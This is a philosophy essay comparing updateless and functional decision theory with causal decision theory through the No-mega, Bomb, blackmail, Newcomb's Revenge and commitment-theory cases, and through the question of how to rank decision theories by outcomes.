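An updateless agent goes back to an earlier state of belief, and the advice she gets depends on how far back she goes. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that before meeting either of them, you think you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. The policies are then worth:

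- pay Omega: (1 − p) × 4,950
- refuse Omega: p × 10,000

Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about a third.

Others replied that once Omega has appeared, you know it exists, whereas No-mega is still imaginary. That is sensible, but an updateless agent who argues this way must explain why she updates on Omega's appearance but not on the coin's result. If she reasons as she would have before hearing of either predictor, she has to consider No-mega and any other predictor she could imagine. One reader suggested that these possibilities cancel out, because a hidden predictor who rewards paying is about as likely as one who rewards refusing. Perhaps they do, but nobody knows how to estimate such probabilities.

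Demski answers that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into it, and that the agent should use the probabilities in that description. In Nesov's problem the description includes a fair coin but not No-mega, so the agent should pay. This gives a definite answer to a problem on paper, but a person who really met Omega would have to decide for herself where the description begins.

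### The Bomb case

MacAskill devised a case called Bomb as a counterexample to FDT. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted you would take the right one, and put nothing there otherwise. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. Her note says she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your acts again.

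Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should pay the $100 and live. To see what an updateless agent does, assume that the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb, and that you would take the left box if it were empty. Let L be how bad burning to death would be, in dollars.

- If your policy is to take the right box on seeing a bomb, you will almost certainly see one and lose $100.
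- If your policy is to take the left box even then, you will almost certainly find it empty and lose nothing. Once in 10^24 cases you burn, so the policy's expected cost is L/10^24.

Taking the left box is the better policy if L is below $10^26. For someone who sets L at $10 million, the risk amounts to an expected loss of far less than a trillionth of a cent, and people run larger risks to save $100. So if she follows the best policy, she takes the left box even though she can see the bomb.

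MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory could give this advice. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would bring her should choose the one that brings her most. You know that the left box would kill you and the right one would cost $100, so under this principle you should take the right one. If nobody should be completely certain of anything, he thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

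Schwarz made the same complaint earlier, about a less deadly case, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, once. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay and seldom approaches those who won't. FDT implies that you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and avoiding it is not one of your options. But he admits that this is "not much of an objection", because Yudkowsky and Soares find paying just as irrational and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Following the same advice is more harmful in MacAskill's case, which may persuade more people, but his case adds no neutral premise.

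Demski replied to MacAskill that pointing to the bomb is like faulting a good bet because it lost. A gambler who accepted odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour has no reason to fault his strategy when he loses. This is a fair defence of the policy but a weaker defence of the act, because the gambler has already lost his money, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still choose to lose only $100.

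The reply also depends on the bad outcome being rare. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), describes a case where it is common. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only the people forecast to painfully cut off their own leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. An updateless agent who values waking enough will cut off her leg, and so will nearly everyone with her policy, so she can't blame bad luck. But she has had thirty years of life that someone with the opposite policy would probably have slept through. The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the fare, and people who think the hitchhiker should pay in town may find it less absurd than Bomb.

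Another reply to MacAskill depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, it took that box. The predictor should then have forecast left, so the bomb is there by mistake. The prediction in this case doesn't depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb, so an updateless agent takes the right box like everyone else.

If the simulated agent did see a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are that agent or the real one. A selfish person could reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because she is about to vanish anyway, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. So she takes the right box. The reader who raised this point conceded that updateless choice does not allow for her kind of selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world without identifying anyone in them as oneself. Before opening her eyes, she would have wanted to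 bind herself to the left box, but she did not do so, and the reader could not say why she should now act as if she had.

### Whether the later act is rational

Yudkowsky and Soares regard taking the left box as rational in itself. The predictor's simulation runs the agent's own decision procedure, so under FDT she chooses as if she were also setting the simulation's output. On this account the later self still has a choice, because she can take either box, the payoffs are unchanged, and her deliberation settles which one she takes.

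If the predictor cannot err, someone who would take the left box on seeing a bomb will never see one. If you do see a bomb, you can infer that you will take the right box before you have thought about it, so by Levi's standard the left box is not an available option. Nobody who sees a bomb ever follows the advice to take the left box. The advice can still matter, because being someone who would follow it keeps you from ever seeing a bomb.

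MacAskill prefers to say that the act is irrational but the disposition behind it may be rational. Under his global causal decision theory, we judge acts, characters, rules and anything else separately, each by what it brings about. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognize cooperative people and will offer them more chances to cooperate. He compares this with chess, where checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces.

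Schwarz discusses a bolder proposal, which he attributes to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that we should bind ourselves now to taking one box in every Newcomb problem, whether or not we expect to face one. Schwarz accepts binding for a problem the agent foresees, but he rejects the blanket version because of a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original problem, but the demon who fills them puts the million in the opaque box only if she has worked out that you would have taken both boxes in the original. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so those bound to one-boxing in the original get $1,000, while committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

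Suppose both predictors are infallible, and you will face the original problem with probability n and the Revenge with probability v. The dispositions are worth:

- one-boxing in the original: 1,000,000n + 1,000v
- two-boxing in the original: 1,000n + 1,001,000v

One-boxing is better if n is more than about 1.001 times v. We can't say whether to bind ourselves without knowing which demon we are more likely to meet. A reader of Schwarz's post answered that many people offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. If so, n is larger than v in the everyday counterparts of these problems.

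Defenders of FDT can also call the Revenge unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and in the Revenge it depends on how she would behave in a different one. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends this restriction and complains that critics would never scrutinize other ways of making decisions so closely. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since each demon pays people for having a disposition that the demon happens to like. But the Revenge is a better argument against a fixed habit of one-boxing than against updateless choice. An updateless agent who took both demons into account would take two boxes in the original problem if v were large enough.

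For Schwarz, a bound agent has no later decision to make. On MacAskill's view she may still have one, because a disposition can be strong without being unbreakable. But if she can still take the right box, his theory tells her to take it. A good disposition therefore helps her against predictors only if it is strong enough to prevent her from following that advice.

### Loyalty to an earlier self

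*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to keep FDT's advice without calling the later act rational. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. The paper says that this commitment is good by definition and that people can make it, much as someone who resolves to get up early may get up even when they don't feel like it.

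In the essay's altered version of Bomb, the right box contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. A man who has made the great commitment sees the live bomb, weeps, and reaches for the right box, but stops inches away. He takes the left box because he feels that anything else would betray his past self.

It is hard to say whether he still has a choice. If he physically cannot touch the right-hand box, his commitment is a lock, and advice cannot help him. If he would merely hate himself for taking it, the commitment is a penalty, and a causal decision theorist would tell him that self-hatred is better than burning to death. If he could take it without hating himself, he has only a resolution, and whether a resolution gives him a reason to act is the question in dispute. The proposal describes a psychological change in what feels like acting correctly, which seems closest to a resolution,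 and leaves open whether anyone could keep to it when their life was at stake.

| Account | Taking the left box with the bomb in view | Whether the later self has a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Rational | Yes, and she should choose the left box |
| MacAskill | Irrational, though the disposition may be worth having | Yes, if she can resist the disposition, and she should |
| Schwarz, if she has bound herself | Not a decision | No |
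| Commitment theory | Loyal, and irrational by the usual standard | Depends on how strongly the commitment holds her |

The essay also changes the question. Someone who has made the great commitment did bind herself earlier, at least in her own mind, but Nesov's problem is about a person who never did, and the essay gives that person no reason to pay. Also, a causal decision theorist who makes the commitment on Wednesday can expect it to influence only forecasts made after Wednesday. The predictor in Bomb is long dead, and if she made her forecast before the commitment, a causal decision theorist had no reason to make the commitment cover it. The author replies to this sort of worry that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves closely enough for it to matter. That is true of actual people, but the reply sets aside the kind of case the essay set out to explain.

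The author's larger reservation is that commitment theory, which is not the author's preferred view, ultimately fails because a full justification has to settle metaphysical questions such as whether other possible versions of oneself are real. A commenter addressed as Wei objected to giving up the word "rational" and wanted an account of rationality that people could simply follow at all times. The author suggested that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with choices and the other with commitments.

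Another commenter asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 in every game where two players divide $10. A player known for this would gain if others gave in, but two such players would get nothing, like Schelling's buyer and seller who both post binding offers. The principle that it is good to do whatever it would have been good to commit to is safe only because it leaves open which commitments are good.

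### Ranking acts and ranking theories

Much of the argument over Bomb is about what it means for a theory to do well. The dominance argument for two-boxing ranks acts, but Sjölander points out that ranking theories requires a measure of what happens when people follow them. He imagines a policy-maker who wants to raise people's average utility and can make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education.

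If people have correct beliefs, and the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts, Sjölander proves that the policy-maker does at least as well with causal as with evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the second condition can fail, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which making people follow causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. Causal decision theory gains each person the $1,000 in the clear box and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it is better if

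Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001.

A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education will make the same forecasts whatever people learn at school, so Δ is 0 and causal decision theory is better by $1,000. A predictor who reads faces or brains may notice what people learned. If Δ is 0.98, evidential decision theory is better by 980,000 − 1,000 = $979,000, which is also what Anna's device was worth on Monday. The two figures are equal because the policy-maker, like Anna on Monday, acts before the forecast.

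A two-boxer can accept this result and recommend teaching children to take one box, yet still take two herself on Friday, when teaching can no longer alter the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares find this odd because anyone would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, and it would be strange to want her to follow an incorrect theory. MacAskill answers that his preference would depend on his daughter's circumstances. If he knew what was in the boxes and the predictor was dead, he would hope she followed causal decision theory. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else.

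Schwarz asks a similar question about an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. He grants that in a world like ours a purely selfish agent might do better with FDT. But he would build a causal decision theorist who cared about other people and had some pride. Such an agent would cooperate with her twin for the twin's sake. She would rather see her secret come out than give in to a blackmailer, so blackmailers would leave her alone. She would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks this problem almost never arises.

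Another of Schwarz's cases shows that even an engineer who judged theories only by their results might not choose FDT. A woman is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably have had none, and she would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore advises her to have children. An engineer who designs only her cannot change what her father did, and can spare her the misery by making her a causal decision theorist. If a policy-maker had instead given the whole family a different theory, she might never have been born.
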